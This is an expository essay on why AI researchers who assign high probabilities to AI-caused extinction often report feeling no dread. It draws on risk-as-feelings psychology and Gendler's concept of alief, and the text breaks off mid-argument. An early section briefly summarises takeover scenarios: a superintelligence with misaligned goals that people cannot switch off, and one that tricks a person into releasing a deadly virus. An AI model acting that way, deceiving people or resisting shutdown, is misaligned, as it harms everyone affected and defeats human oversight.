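# Belief without dread: alief, in-between belief and AI researchers who expect catastrophe but do not feel it

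## What AI researchers say they expect and what they say they feel

Some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers think there is a serious chance that AI will kill everyone on Earth. They say so in public and put a probability on it, and many work full time to prevent it. Several report that the prospect has never felt quite real to them, or that they have not yet taken it in emotionally.

Philosophers of mind have long studied cases where a person's reactions don't match what they sincerely profess. In a typical example, a man is certain that a spider is harmless but cannot bring himself to pick it up. AI researchers who expect catastrophe seem to have the opposite split, believing in the danger without feeling the fear. Tamar Gendler explains such splits with a second kind of mental state, which she calls alief. An alief links an image to a feeling and an urge to act, and cues trigger it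 whatever the person believes. Eric Schwitzgebel thinks that a divided person may be in between believing and not believing, so that neither description is accurate. Other philosophers hold that people believe whatever they sincerely judge to be true, while others think conduct is a better guide to belief. These accounts differ on whether someone who calmly gives a 20% chance of extinction really believes it.

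### The number and what it stands for

People in the field call the number p(doom), short for "probability of doom". L'Express, in *La probabilité que l'IA détruise l'humanité*, traces the term to a Boston programmer in 2009 and credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and gloomiest writers on the subject, with spreading it. A p(doom) is a credence, a degree of belief given as a probability between 0 and 1. One traditional way to explain credences is through bets. Someone whose credence in rain tomorrow is 0.4 regards 40 pence as a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains. Nobody could collect on a ticket that pays out at human extinction, so a bet can help explain a p(doom) but cannot test it.

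A researcher who gives a 40% chance that AI will kill everyone also gives a 60% chance that it won't. The researcher therefore does not believe, in the everyday yes-or-no sense, that AI will kill everyone, but may still fully believe the actual claim, which is that the chance is 40%. It is easy to miss this when asking whether researchers "really believe it".

L'Express found that people in the industry put the risk of AI catastrophe at anything from 0.1% to 100%. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic (alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, in a post quoted in Shendruk (2026), *Stop trusting the extinction math*. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who shared a Nobel Prize and left Google in 2023, has repeatedly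 given 10% to 20%, which he calls a "wild guess" in Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, gave one in three within ten years, according to a tabloid report of a talk, RadarOnline's *Ex-Google Researcher Claims AI Could 'Kill Mankind' in the Next Decade* (2026). Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives no figure in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, but calls the death of everyone the most likely outcome.

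These people are not all estimating the same thing. Hubinger and Soares mean that every human dies. Hinton's 10% to 20% is sometimes the chance that AI systems "take over" and sometimes the chance that they wipe people out. Some estimates have a deadline and others have none. Harford (2026) criticizes this inconsistency, among other things, in *The problem with P(doom)*. He draws on the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who says an honest forecast requires defining the event, setting a date and waiting. Waiting can't settle a forecast of human extinction, because nobody would be left to check it if it came true. Harford also reports a much lower estimate from a project that Tetlock has joined, in which AI forecasters put the chance of AI killing around a billion people by 2050 at under 5%. Shendruk objects more bluntly that p(doom) rests on no data.

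Both critics may be right about the numbers as forecasts. But people can sincerely give badly founded estimates, so the numbers may still be evidence of what those people believe.

In the common outline of the catastrophe, companies keep making AI systems more capable until some outperform people at nearly everything, including science and strategy, which researchers call superintelligence. Such a system pursues goals over long periods without supervision, and its goals conflict with human interests because its makers did not manage to give it exactly the goals they intended. It does not have to hate people to harm them. CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?* retells the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of a system built to make paperclips that turns all available matter, including people, into paperclips. People may be unable to switch off such a system once it is better at strategy than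 they are.

Accounts of how the killing would happen are much vaguer. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting non-profit, told Scripps News that a superintelligent system could trick a person into making and releasing a deadly virus. Soares suggested that it might instead build organisms itself in an automated laboratory. Eric Xing, who holds doctorates in both microbiology and computer science, replied that making a virus takes the right sequence, temperature and order of steps, and that a single error ruins the result. Some of those who worry decline to name a method because, they say, nobody can foresee what something much cleverer would do. CNA's sceptical commentator compares this to asking the family dog to imagine thermonuclear war.

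### What they report feeling

Hubinger's post began, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" This is an avowal, a sincere statement of what one takes oneself to believe. An avowal differs from a judgment, which is the conscious act of taking something to be true or probable at a given moment. Hubinger has presumably made this judgment, perhaps many times, but his avowal reported a standing state of mind. A sincere avowal is not a lie, but it may still be mistaken, since people are sometimes wrong about their own minds. Several of the philosophical accounts depend on this possibility. Affect, meaning feeling or emotion together with its bodily side, such as a tight stomach or a bad night's sleep, is distinct from both avowal and judgment. Hubinger's post does not report any affect.

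Joe Carlsmith has described his own feelings about AI risk in unusual detail. He holds a doctorate in philosophy from Oxford, and in 2023 he was studying catastrophic risk from AI at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. That year he wrote an essay about those feelings and discussed them on a Future of Life Institute podcast, *Joe Carlsmith on How We Change Our Minds About AI Risk* (2023). He laughed when he first heard about the danger in 2013, but after reading more he came to take the argument seriously. "At an emotional level, though, it didn't feel real," he writes in the essay. He could picture charred cities after a nuclear war, and sores and hazmat suits in a pandemic, but for AI he had "nano-bots", which he was bad at imagining. When he asked someone at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where he worked for a time, how he should picture the end, the person said "whirling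 knives".

He was not the only one. As he got deeper into the field, he met some people who were frightened or depressed by it and many who were not. He did not think the calm ones were protecting their mental health, or at least not very consciously. They were convinced intellectually, but their "gut", by which he means the quick, bodily, unreflective side of a person, still expected normality. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he adds that a person can have a correct abstract model of something while treating it at a gut level as a game or a conversation, a set of concepts to move around.

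Carlsmith's account of his colleagues is an impression with no count behind it, and it describes the years before 2023. It still carries some weight because it goes against his own interest. He works on persuading people that the danger is real, and sceptics can easily use his admission that it did not feel real to him or to many of his colleagues. By the time he wrote the essay, he had become more worried at a gut level, after a series of new AI systems that he had more or less expected. His explicit estimate had also risen. In 2021 he put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and he soon more than doubled it.

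Hinton said something similar in June 2025 on Steven Bartlett's podcast *The Diary of a CEO* (transcript in The Singju Post, 2025). He told Bartlett that one can see the threat intellectually but that coming to terms with it emotionally is very hard: "I haven't come to terms with it emotionally yet." It is less clear than in Carlsmith's case that the feeling is missing. Hinton, then 77, was not worried for himself, but he said he did not like to think about what could happen to his children, or to his nephews and nieces and their children, because it could be awful. Someone who avoids a thought for that reason already has some feeling about it, so his words fit a person who keeps dread at a distance better than one who never felt it.

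Carlsmith and Hinton also differ in how they reached their numbers. Carlsmith's came out of an explicit argument, and his gut feeling lagged behind it. Hinton says his own 10% to 20% is "just gut". He told Bartlett that when he is slightly depressed he thinks "people are toast", and that when he is cheerful he thinks people will find a way. His outlook, if not the number he quotes, changes with his mood, so not every researcher has a cool calculation that is separate from their emotions.

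Bartlett also brought up a clip of Elon Musk, who runs his own AI company, discussing what to tell one's children about careers when AI can do everything. Musk says that to some extent he needs "deliberate suspension of disbelief" to stay motivated. He is talking about the point of work, not extinction, but he gives the plainest admission of relying on a technique, which Carlsmith's calm colleagues, as he describes them, did not need.

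Others can give reasons for being calm. Ozy Brennan interviewed people who expect superintelligence soon and are relaxed about it for an article in *Asterisk* magazine, and *Ozy in Asterisk on coping with AI doom* gives an extract. Matthew Gray, a board member of Lightcone Infrastructure, a non-profit that supports the community working on these risks, says that he was born with one terminal condition, ageing, later acquired another, multiple sclerosis, and now has a third, AI. He is not very worried about the multiple sclerosis because he is "pretty sure the robots will kill me first". Brennan, whom an actuarial table gives another 47 years, objected that it would be upsetting to learn there were only five. The interviewees thought this naive, because cancer, a car or a nuclear war could always have cut the 47 years short. In their view, AI makes an existing problem significantly worse.

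Gray's calm differs from the unreality that Carlsmith describes. Gray talks as if his death by AI were real enough to him to rank against his diseases. An interview cannot show whether he feels that way or is using a good line to keep the feeling away. Brennan also sought out calm people, so the article cannot show how common they are. One commenter on the post did not recognise the attitude at all. The commenter hopes to be remembered for their work after they die, and called an apocalypse that wipes out the work as well "a pretty nasty thing to think about".

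### Someone who does feel it

*A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* is an essay of advice to others who expect the worst, and its writer does feel dread. The writer compares the expectation to having a loved one with a terminal illness and an uncertain, smallish number of years to live, except that the patient is everyone, including the writer. The writer grieves for lost lives and also for a lost hope that science might soon let people live for thousands of years. The essay quotes a 2015 wedding speech expressing that hope, and the writer reports crying because it will not happen. The writer then had a daughter and feels responsible for having brought her into a doomed world, saying, "I don't know that she even gets an adolescence."

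The writer thinks the feeling should be kept and considers distraction cheating. On this view, someone who correctly believes in doom but never thinks about it is, in effect, hardly better off than someone who does not believe in it. The writer, who has a phrase tattooed on the left wrist as a reminder, recommends making room for the grief without fighting it, while continuing to eat well, play with one's child and work on the problem.

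The *Slow Guide* puts the chance that things go well at perhaps 3% or 5%, while Carlsmith in 2021 gave about that chance to things going badly. Some of the difference in feeling between its writer and Carlsmith may simply come from the difference between a 95% and a 5% chance of catastrophe, so it doesn't show that only one of them has really absorbed the belief. Probability can't explain all of the difference, since Gray is also pretty sure that AI will kill him and makes jokes about it.

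More people may be becoming frightened, but not all the statements offered as evidence report fear. Mother Jones, in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), treats three statements as signs of one rising panic. They were made in the weeks after METR, a research group that tests AI systems, reported in November 2026 that AI development at Anthropic was running very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because AI systems were helping with it. Only Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, reported a feeling, writing that he was "scared, sad, and angry". Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board and was speaking for himself, saw a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. Ajeya Cotra of METR expected that AI systems that had repeatedly improved themselves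 could easily overpower human civilisation. Christiano and Cotra state what they expect in fairly level sentences, and a reader who infers terror from them is assuming a link between estimating a risk and feeling afraid of it, which Carlsmith found missing in himself.

Surveys provide little evidence about whether AI researchers fear the catastrophe they expect. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems, but a person can hold that opinion about policy with or without fear. No survey turned up on how AI safety researchers feel about the risk they estimate, or on whether it has changed their savings or their plans for children. It is therefore unknown how many of them expect catastrophe without feeling dread,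 and claims about this rest on a handful of people who chose to talk about themselves.

### Three gaps

The testimony runs together several things that can come apart.

Carlsmith's colleagues stated a high probability of something terrible but felt little or none of the emotion that usually goes with such an expectation. A medical prognosis gives a rough idea of what people usually feel. People who learn from a doctor that they have a one in five chance of dying within a few years tend to be shaken, and a researcher who gives a 20% chance that everyone will die, themselves included, has on paper received similar news.

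Carlsmith's blank where the burning cities ought to be is a gap between the probability he assigns to catastrophe and his ability to picture it. A person may feel little because they have nothing particular to picture, but imagining a catastrophe and dreading it are still distinct. Most viewers of disaster films picture the scene in great detail and remain unmoved, and someone can be full of dread without being able to say what the dreaded thing would look like. AI catastrophe is hard to picture partly because, if the danger comes from a mind that outthinks everyone, any definite picture of its method is probably wrong. Carlsmith remarks in the Future of Life Institute interview that people hold back from writing concrete stories for this reason, but he thinks they should write them anyway, to give people something to react to emotionally. Hinton offers a concrete image of his own, telling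 an interviewer quoted by Fortune that the best way to understand the situation emotionally is to think of owning a really cute tiger cub.

Hinton told Bartlett that fear of cyberattacks had made him "radically" change what he does, one of the few areas where this had happened. He reasoned that attackers might bring down a Canadian bank and sell the shares it held for its customers, so he split his own and his children's money between three banks. This danger is tiny compared with extinction, but it is easy to picture, and it affected both his feelings and what he did with his savings.

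The gap between the probability researchers state and how they act is the hardest to judge. It concerns dispositions, which are tendencies to act, think or feel a certain way in certain circumstances. People have them even if those circumstances never arise, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody drops it. Someone who thinks the world may end soon should presumably have some unusual dispositions. One reader of Brennan's post asked whether the interviewees' "revealed preferences", an economist's term for what people want, judging by their choices, matched their talk. The reader found the changes they had made to their lives mundane and underwhelming next to the end of the world, but suggested some excuses. The interviewees may lack social permission to behave strangely. They are also uncertain, and drastic steps could leave them badly off if the world survives. Holidays and childcare may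 also be the best use of their time.

Uncertainty is a strong excuse for carrying on as normal. Someone who puts extinction at 10% within a decade still sees a 90% chance of needing somewhere to live when the decade is over, so it makes sense to keep paying the mortgage. Ordinary conduct is also poor evidence that the feeling is missing. The *Slow Guide* describes feeling the doom constantly while going on with tasty meals and long drives. People's choice of work, moreover, often follows their estimate closely. Carlsmith says in the interview that an abstract model of AI progress was guiding his behaviour well before it felt concrete, and his choice of work supports this. Hinton calls warning people his main mission. Jacob Coxon, whom CNA quotes on his colleagues' earnest belief that AI could kill everyone, resigned from Anthropic after four months.

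### Ana

Real people are seldom on record about all of this at once, so an invented researcher, Ana, will make the theories easier to compare. Ana puts the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2050 at 40%. She is sincere. She defends the number to friends who think it absurd and colleagues who think it low, has changed her mind about details when they made good points, and gains nothing by exaggerating. Some years ago she left a well-paid software job to work on AI safety because of the risk, and she said so at the time.

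She also sleeps well. Her pulse does not change when she says "extinction" in a meeting, and if someone asks her what the last week would be like, she answers in general terms and soon returns to the argument. Every month she pays into a pension that she cannot draw until after 2050. She estimates at most a 60% chance that anyone will be alive to draw one. That may still be high enough to justify saving, but she has never calculated whether it is.

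Last spring a company released a new model. A year earlier, Ana had predicted in writing that a system released around then would be able to do a certain kind of research task without help. One evening she gave the model such a task, and it succeeded. She felt a jolt, pushed her chair back and said "oh" aloud, though no one else was in the room. The next morning a colleague asked whether her estimate had gone up. She answered truthfully that it was still 40%, because the model had done only what she expected.

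## Why people can judge a danger likely without fearing it

Many people are nervous on planes and relaxed in cars, although they know that a car accident is more likely. Ana resembles the relaxed driver, except that her danger is far larger. Psychologists have documented many such mismatches. *Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) explains them by proposing that people's judgments of a risk and their feelings about it have partly different causes.

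### What feeds the judgment and what feeds the fear

Economists and most decision researchers shared an older view in which a person facing a risk judges how bad each possible outcome would be and how likely it is, then combines the two. In expected utility theory, the standard version, an option's value is the sum of p × u over its possible outcomes, where p is an outcome's probability and u is its utility, meaning how good or bad it is for the person. In this view, fear is a by-product that plays no part in the choice. Some theorists included emotions that people expect to have later, such as regret over a lost bet, but an expected regret is just one more outcome in the sum. Loewenstein and colleagues were interested in the fear, worry or dread that people feel before the outcome.

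Loewenstein and colleagues kept part of the older view, that people judge risks by probability and severity and that the judgment usually produces some feeling. Feelings also influence the judgment. In one experiment, people who had just read sad newspaper stories gave higher estimates for causes of death such as floods and disease than people who had read happy ones. Hinton described something similar when he said that his outlook darkens with his mood. Loewenstein and colleagues added that feelings also respond to things that barely affect the judgment, and that feelings affect behaviour directly. When feeling and judgment conflict, they argue, the feeling often determines what the person does.

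One of the strongest influences on feeling is how vividly a person pictures the outcome. Hearing that a man "sustained fatal injuries" in a car accident moves people less than hearing that a lorry rolled onto his car and crushed his skull, though he dies in both accounts. In another study, people offered more for flight insurance against death from "terrorist acts" than for insurance against death from all possible causes, which no set of probabilities could justify because all causes include terrorism. Insurers struggle to sell flood cover even at heavily subsidised rates. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that the thought of a flood does not call up very vivid images, and Carlsmith's image of "nano-bots" was even less vivid.

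Fear also depends on how soon the danger will come. Experimenters told volunteers that they would receive an electric shock after a wait of one to twelve minutes, and those with the longest wait had slower heart rates and reported less anxiety. Ned Welch, who co-wrote *Risk as Feelings*, offered students a dollar to tell a joke in front of their class the following week. Nine agreed and 49 declined. When the day came, he let everyone reconsider. Six of the nine backed out, although the task had not changed, and none of the 49 volunteered. A catastrophe that may come by 2050 is much further off than anything in these experiments.

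Personal experience also affects how much people fear a danger. People who have been through a flood or an earthquake, or know someone who has, are much more likely to buy insurance against one. The difference remained when researchers compared people with the same expectations, so it doesn't come only from a higher estimate of the risk. Loewenstein and colleagues add that evolution seems to have prepared people to fear some things more readily than others. People fear snakes, spiders and heights even when they know that these are harmless, but often don't fear guns, cars and cigarettes even when they know that these kill. Loewenstein and colleagues suspect that fear may lag behind judgment for any danger that evolution has not prepared people for, and AI is one of these.

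### Fear and probability

Fear responds only weakly to probability. In a group of older laboratory studies, volunteers sat through a countdown, knowing the probability that it would end in a painful shock. Their heart rate and skin conductance (a measure of sweating) rose with the strength of the shock they expected, but the probability made no difference unless it was zero. Loewenstein and colleagues attribute this to the link between fear and mental images, since people picture being shocked in much the same way whether the chance is small or large. Other participants priced risky investments and rated how worried they would be while waiting for the result. The probabilities affected their prices but hardly affected their worry ratings.

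If fear of AI works like this, the difference between a 5% and a 95% chance of catastrophe explains less of the difference in feeling between Carlsmith and the writer of the *Slow Guide* than one might expect. A researcher whose estimate rises from 5% to 40% would probably not become noticeably more frightened if they still had no clear picture of the catastrophe.

Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, tested whether probability also matters less to people's choices when the outcome is emotional. In one experiment, they asked participants for the most they would pay to avoid either losing $20 or receiving a brief but painful electric shock. Loewenstein and colleagues report the prices.

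| Outcome to avoid | Price at a 1% chance | Price at a 99% chance | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 | 18 times |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 | about 1.4 times |

The average loss from a 1% chance of losing $20 is 20 cents, and from a 99% chance it is $19.80, so the participants overpaid at the low end but broadly followed the odds. They almost ignored the odds when paying to avoid the shock. If they had paid in proportion to its probability, a person who paid $7 at 1% would have paid $693 at 99%.

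The result is hard to reconcile with expected utility theory and its best-known rival, prospect theory. Prospect theory replaces the probability p with a weight w(p), which is larger than p when p is small and smaller than p when p is large. The value of a single possible outcome x is w(p) × v(x), where v(x) is how good or bad x seems. Since w does not depend on x, raising the probability from 1% to 99% should multiply the amount people will pay to avoid an outcome by the same factor for every outcome, assuming that they pay in proportion to value. Rottenstreich and Hsee concluded that the weight does depend on the outcome, and that it changes less with probability for emotional outcomes than for money.

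In another of their experiments, they asked 40 people to imagine choosing between $50 and a kiss from a favourite film star. When people were certain to get the prize they chose, 35% chose the kiss. When they had only a 1% chance of getting it, 70% did. Apparently the low odds reduced the appeal of the kiss less than that of the $50.

This experiment failed to replicate on a large scale. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) retested 28 published psychology findings on samples from 36 countries and territories. Fifteen replicated, with statistically significant effects in the original direction, but this one did not. Among the 7,218 people given the choice, 47% preferred the kiss at a 1% chance and 51% preferred it when it was certain, a small difference in the opposite direction from the original result. The open-science group FORRT's atlas of replications lists this as the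 only retest of *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* and records it as a failure.

Klein and colleagues did not retest the shock prices, but another experiment from the paper that reported them clearly failed to replicate, which is a reason to trust those prices less. The failure does not undermine the countdown studies, which are separate work and measured bodily arousal rather than what people would choose or pay. It is reasonable to think that fear itself is fairly insensitive to probability, but much less certain that emotional outcomes make people's choices insensitive to it too.

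### Fear as a cause of behaviour

Welch ran his joke experiment again, but this time about half the students watched two minutes of Stanley Kubrick's horror film *The Shining* before deciding whether to volunteer. Only 6% of them did, against 33% of the rest. The film contained no information about how a joke would go down in class, so the fear seems to have changed the decision without any new reason for it, though it could also have worked by making the joke seem more likely to fall flat. Separately, Loewenstein and colleagues asked 115 students to imagine finding out that their taxi driver was drunk, with a five-mile walk as the only alternative. The students thought that they would be more worried than the average student, and also more likely to get out. The larger the difference in worry they predicted, the larger the difference in behavior they tended to predict, with a correlation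 of 0.58 (0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one).

The neurologist Antonio Damasio and his colleagues studied people who seem to know about a risk without feeling it. Players drew cards from four decks. Two paid $100 a card but had occasional losses so large that anyone who kept drawing from them lost money overall. The other two paid $50 a card and were safer. Players with damage to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, understood the game and wanted to win. Yet after a big loss they went back to the dangerous decks sooner than other players did, and they often went bankrupt. The other players began to sweat slightly before drawing from a dangerous deck, but the patients did not.

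Loewenstein and colleagues caution that the brain damage may have impaired more than fear, so the experiment does not prove that missing fear caused the losses. Fearlessness is not always a handicap, either. If the frightening decks had been the profitable ones, the patients would have done better than everyone else. Fear has kept many employees' retirement savings in safe funds that earned far less than shares would have.

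Cottle and Klineberg, whom Loewenstein and colleagues cite, went further in 1974, arguing that people care about distant or uncertain consequences only to the extent that thinking about them causes some feeling now. This is hard to reconcile with Ana, who gave up a good salary because of a danger that does not raise her pulse, or with Carlsmith, whose abstract model guided his work before it felt concrete. Perhaps other feelings moved them, such as a sense of duty or an interest in the problem. Loewenstein and colleagues claim only that judgment influences behaviour partly through feeling, so their account fits both cases without that assumption, and it fits Hinton's three banks too.

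### Dangers that people know only from descriptions

Elke Weber, who co-wrote *Risk as Feelings*, applied these ideas to climate change in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (2006). She distinguishes risks people learn about by living with them from risks they learn about from summaries, and illustrates the difference with two decks of cards. One deck paid $9 on every card. The other paid $10 on nine cards out of ten and nothing on the tenth, which also averages $9. Some participants turned over as many cards as they liked before choosing a deck to draw from for real money, and 24% of them took the sure $9. Others saw pie charts of the decks' contents, and 72% of them took the sure $9.

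The difference arises because people who sample a deck may never draw a blank, and if they do, it was probably several draws ago and counts for less than the latest cards. People who look at a pie chart see the blank at once. The choices reversed when the rare card was a win. Offered either a sure $1 or a one-in-ten chance of $10, most of those who sampled took the dollar and most of those who saw the chart gambled. Learning from experience makes people underrate rare events most of the time and overrate them just after one has happened. Weber suggests this is one reason doctors recommend vaccines that some parents refuse. The doctors remember thousands of children with no side effects, while the parents have read that one child in 14,000 has a seizure.

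According to Weber, neither way of learning made global warming frightening in 2006. In many regions few people had yet suffered harm that they could trace to it, so experience gave even farmers and fishermen little cause for alarm. What people read about it was abstract, statistical and about the distant future. She argues that people think of coastal flooding in 30 or 50 years in general terms, but think of a hurricane due tomorrow in concrete details, which stir emotion. She expected alarm to grow as more people experienced the consequences themselves, though perhaps too late.

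AI extinction is an extreme case of a risk known only from description, because nobody has lived through it. If people's gut expectations follow recent experience, as those of Weber's card players did, then a long run of days on which AI killed nobody would lead them to expect normality, which is what Carlsmith found in his colleagues. Researchers do experience AI systems getting better, and this raised Carlsmith's gut-level worry.

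The fit isn't perfect, though, because in the card game a description made people more cautious about a rare loss. Weber grants that people who are given statistics sometimes exaggerate a small risk and sometimes ignore it, and she suspects that their reaction depends on the kind of danger. The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues had found that dread and unfamiliarity in particular make a hazard feel risky, and that dread is highest for catastrophes people cannot control, such as nuclear fallout. Weber thought that global warming could seem familiar and fairly controllable, since a person can always move somewhere cooler. AI extinction seems neither, so on Slovic's scheme it should be terrifying. The scheme doesn't explain why it terrifies only some of the people who expect it.

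Weber also describes the "single action bias". People who worry about a danger tend to do one thing about it and then stop, whether or not it was the best thing, presumably because doing something relieves the worry. In the early 1990s, farmers who were concerned about global warming tended to change how they farmed, change how they sold their crops, or lobby the government, but they rarely did more than one of these. Ana's change of career could have relieved most of her worry in the same way. This explanation only applies to people who were once worried, and Carlsmith writes that the danger had not felt real to him in the first place.

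### What is known about worry over AI

Measuring how closely fear of AI follows judged risk requires asking the same people for their p(doom) and how worried they feel. In 2001, Loewenstein and colleagues urged risk researchers to routinely collect data on both risk judgments and feelings, ideally with physical measurements as well. A search found no study since 2024 that does this for AI, though one may exist, so there is no correlation to report.

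Surveys have collected a good deal of data on how likely people think an AI catastrophe is, but these data don't measure fear. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and the 1,321 who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event gave a mean of 50.5% on a similar question before the event. The audience had chosen to hear about the danger, so the figure doesn't describe the public. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) comes closer to measuring worry. It asks AI experts whether artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across the board, is "too far away to be worth worrying about", and correlates the answers with their other opinions.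 But an expert can think something is worth worrying about without worrying, as Carlsmith's colleagues apparently did.

In the psychological research, people's fears often don't match their estimates of danger, so calm in AI researchers is not evidence of anything peculiar to them, such as unusual coldness or a habit of abstraction.

The same causes may not be at work in AI researchers. Most of the evidence concerns laypeople, many of them students, and small or familiar risks such as a brief shock or an awkward joke. Unlike these participants, some AI researchers have thought about the danger they study every working day for a decade. That much attention might make extinction vivid or turn it into a routine technical problem, and we cannot tell which from these experiments. The climate scientists in Weber's paper are a closer comparison, because they too study a vast and mostly future danger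 for a living. She expected them to rate it as more serious than the public did, partly because they rely more on analysis and partly because some of them see the damage first-hand in the Arctic or on Pacific islands. She gives no figures for how frightened they were.

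## Alief: Gendler's account of reactions that contradict belief

Psychologists can explain why a person's fear conflicts with their judgment without deciding what kind of mental state the fear is, but philosophers who study belief have to decide. The man who can't pick up the harmless spider might partly believe that it is dangerous, or his reluctance might not involve a belief at all. Gendler, a philosopher at Yale, takes the second view. *Alief and Belief* (Gendler, 2008) argues that belief, desire and imagination cannot explain such reactions without alief.

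### The glass walkway

The Grand Canyon Skywalk, a horseshoe of glass and steel that opened in March 2007, extends 70 feet beyond the canyon's rim, 4,000 feet above its floor. A reporter who visited that spring saw a woman clutching the glass side with one hand and a security guard's arm with the other, afraid to move towards the transparent centre. Other visitors walked out to the middle. Gendler thinks these walkers obviously believe the glass will hold, because nobody with the slightest doubt would step onto it. But they also have an alief, whose content is roughly "Really high up, long long way down" and then "Get off!!"

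Gendler explains the reaction by comparing the Skywalk with a wooden porch. On the porch, what people see agrees with their belief that the floor is solid, and they walk across without a thought. On the Skywalk, they see what looks like the edge of a cliff. The sight makes them anxious and tenses their muscles for a retreat, and the mismatch between their vision and their sense of balance makes them dizzy. They hesitate because the readiness to retreat competes with their intention to keep walking.

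Raising the stakes doesn't remove the hesitation. Gendler imagines having to cross a glass bridge over a chasm to save her child. She thinks she would cross, completely certain that the bridge was sturdy, and would still shudder. This differs from what the philosopher H. H. Price called a "half-belief", which people throw off when it becomes inconvenient. Price described a man who avoids walking under ladders but goes under one without a qualm when he is about to miss a train.

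### The definition, part by part

Gendler provisionally defines a typical alief as a mental state "with associatively linked content that is representational, affective and behavioral". Something in the person's surroundings or in their own mind triggers it, whether or not they notice.

"Associatively linked" means that the parts of an alief tend to occur together, so that one calls up the rest, but they don't form a claim. "This glass holds cyanide" has propositional content, so it can be true or false and can serve as a premise in an inference, whereas "Cyanide, dangerous, avoid" has only associative content, from which nothing can be inferred.

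The representational part is what the person sees or thinks of, such as the drop. The affective part is the feeling, such as fear. The behavioral part is a readiness to move, such as to step back. An alief makes the movement more likely but doesn't include carrying it out, which is why most of the Skywalk walkers stay on the glass. Gendler allows that some aliefs may have no obvious feeling or may ready no clear movement.

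An alief is occurrent while it is active. A person has it dispositionally if some cue would activate it, even if she never encounters that cue. Someone who has never been near a cliff may have the Skywalk alief dispositionally. Gendler adds that the cue must not create the alief, since otherwise people would count as already having every reaction they could ever acquire.

According to Gendler, a person acquires aliefs through her own experiences or inherits them because of her ancestors' experiences. In a companion paper, *Alief in Action (and Reaction)* (2008), she describes an alief as roughly "an innate or habitual propensity" to respond to an apparent stimulus in a particular way. Fear of heights is an innate example. Her example of a habitual alief comes from a trip to Baltimore, when she had left her wallet at home in New Haven. She borrowed cash from a friend, explained that she needed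 it because she didn't have her wallet, and began searching her bag for the wallet to put the cash in. Her reaction came from a habit of reaching for her wallet when she handled money, not from fear, and it occurred even while she was saying aloud that the wallet wasn't there.

Gendler chose the name "alief" because aliefs are "associative, automatic, and arational". She thinks people share them with other animals, and that children have them before they have beliefs.

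### Sugar labelled as poison

The psychologist Paul Rozin and his colleagues produced similar reactions in the laboratory. In the procedure that *Head versus heart* (Rozin, Grant and colleagues, 2007) describes, participants watched an experimenter pour sugar from a commercial package into two clean bottles. They then chose which bottle to label as sugar and which as sodium cyanide, a poison. Most were more reluctant to drink sugar water made from the bottle they had labelled as cyanide. Gendler quotes Rozin's remark that they knew this was foolish but felt the reluctance anyway. On her account, they believed that both bottles held sugar, but the label set off the alief "cyanide, dangerous, avoid".

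Rozin, Markwith and Ross (1990), in *The Sympathetic Magical Law of Similarity, Nominal Realism and Neglect of Negatives*, changed the labels. One now read "sucrose, table sugar" and the other "not sodium cyanide, not poison", with a red skull and crossbones preceded by the word "not". Participants were still somewhat reluctant to drink from the second bottle, although its label was true and reassuring. The effect was weaker than in the first experiment. Gendler calls the reluctance considerable, but in the summary of the experiment it is only "some reluctance".

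The findings seem secure. Cognition and Culture's *Do people ever engage in “magical thinking”?* calls the experimental literature solid and disputes only how psychologists explain it. Gendler's other laboratory evidence is weaker. Her pre-publication draft (Gendler 2007) relied on experiments in which people who had unscrambled sentences containing words about old age then walked more slowly to the lift. Other laboratories have since failed to reproduce that result, so the walkway and the bottles are better support for her case.

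Rozin and his colleagues also found that money weakens these reactions. They asked one group of students to rate how unpleasant it would be to wear, for three hours, a freshly laundered sweater that a convicted murderer had once worn, and 82% rated it worse than a new one. They asked another group how much they would pay to avoid wearing it, and only 48% would pay anything. This partly supports Gendler's claim that such people, if asked to bet, will bet according to their beliefs. Those who would pay may have wanted to avoid an unpleasant feeling without thinking that the sweater was dangerous. All of the prices were hypothetical.

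### Why belief, imagination and desire are not enough

Gendler first argues that the walker's beliefs cannot explain her reaction. The argument works by elimination.

1. The Skywalk walker believes that the glass is safe. She says so without hesitation, would bet on it, draws conclusions from it, and walks out.
2. Her shudder does not fit this belief.
3. She is not trying to mislead anyone, as a card player does who hides a good hand.
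4. She is not deceiving herself. A parent who can't face a child's crime resists admitting it, but the walker readily admits that the glass is safe.
5. She is not unsure. If she were, she would come off the glass feeling lucky, as if she had survived a round of Russian roulette.
6. She has not forgotten that the glass is safe, or she would do something much more dramatic than hesitate.
7. So something other than her beliefs, or doubts about them, causes the shudder.

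Gendler uses the "not sodium cyanide" bottle to rule out the obvious explanation, that people are imagining the danger. On this explanation, the walker imagines falling, and people who see the cyanide label imagine poison.

1. To believe that a bottle holds cyanide is to regard this as true. To imagine it is also to regard it as true, within the imagined scene.
2. People hesitate over the bottle labelled "not sodium cyanide".
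3. They believe that it holds sugar.
4. The label invites them to imagine that it holds no cyanide.
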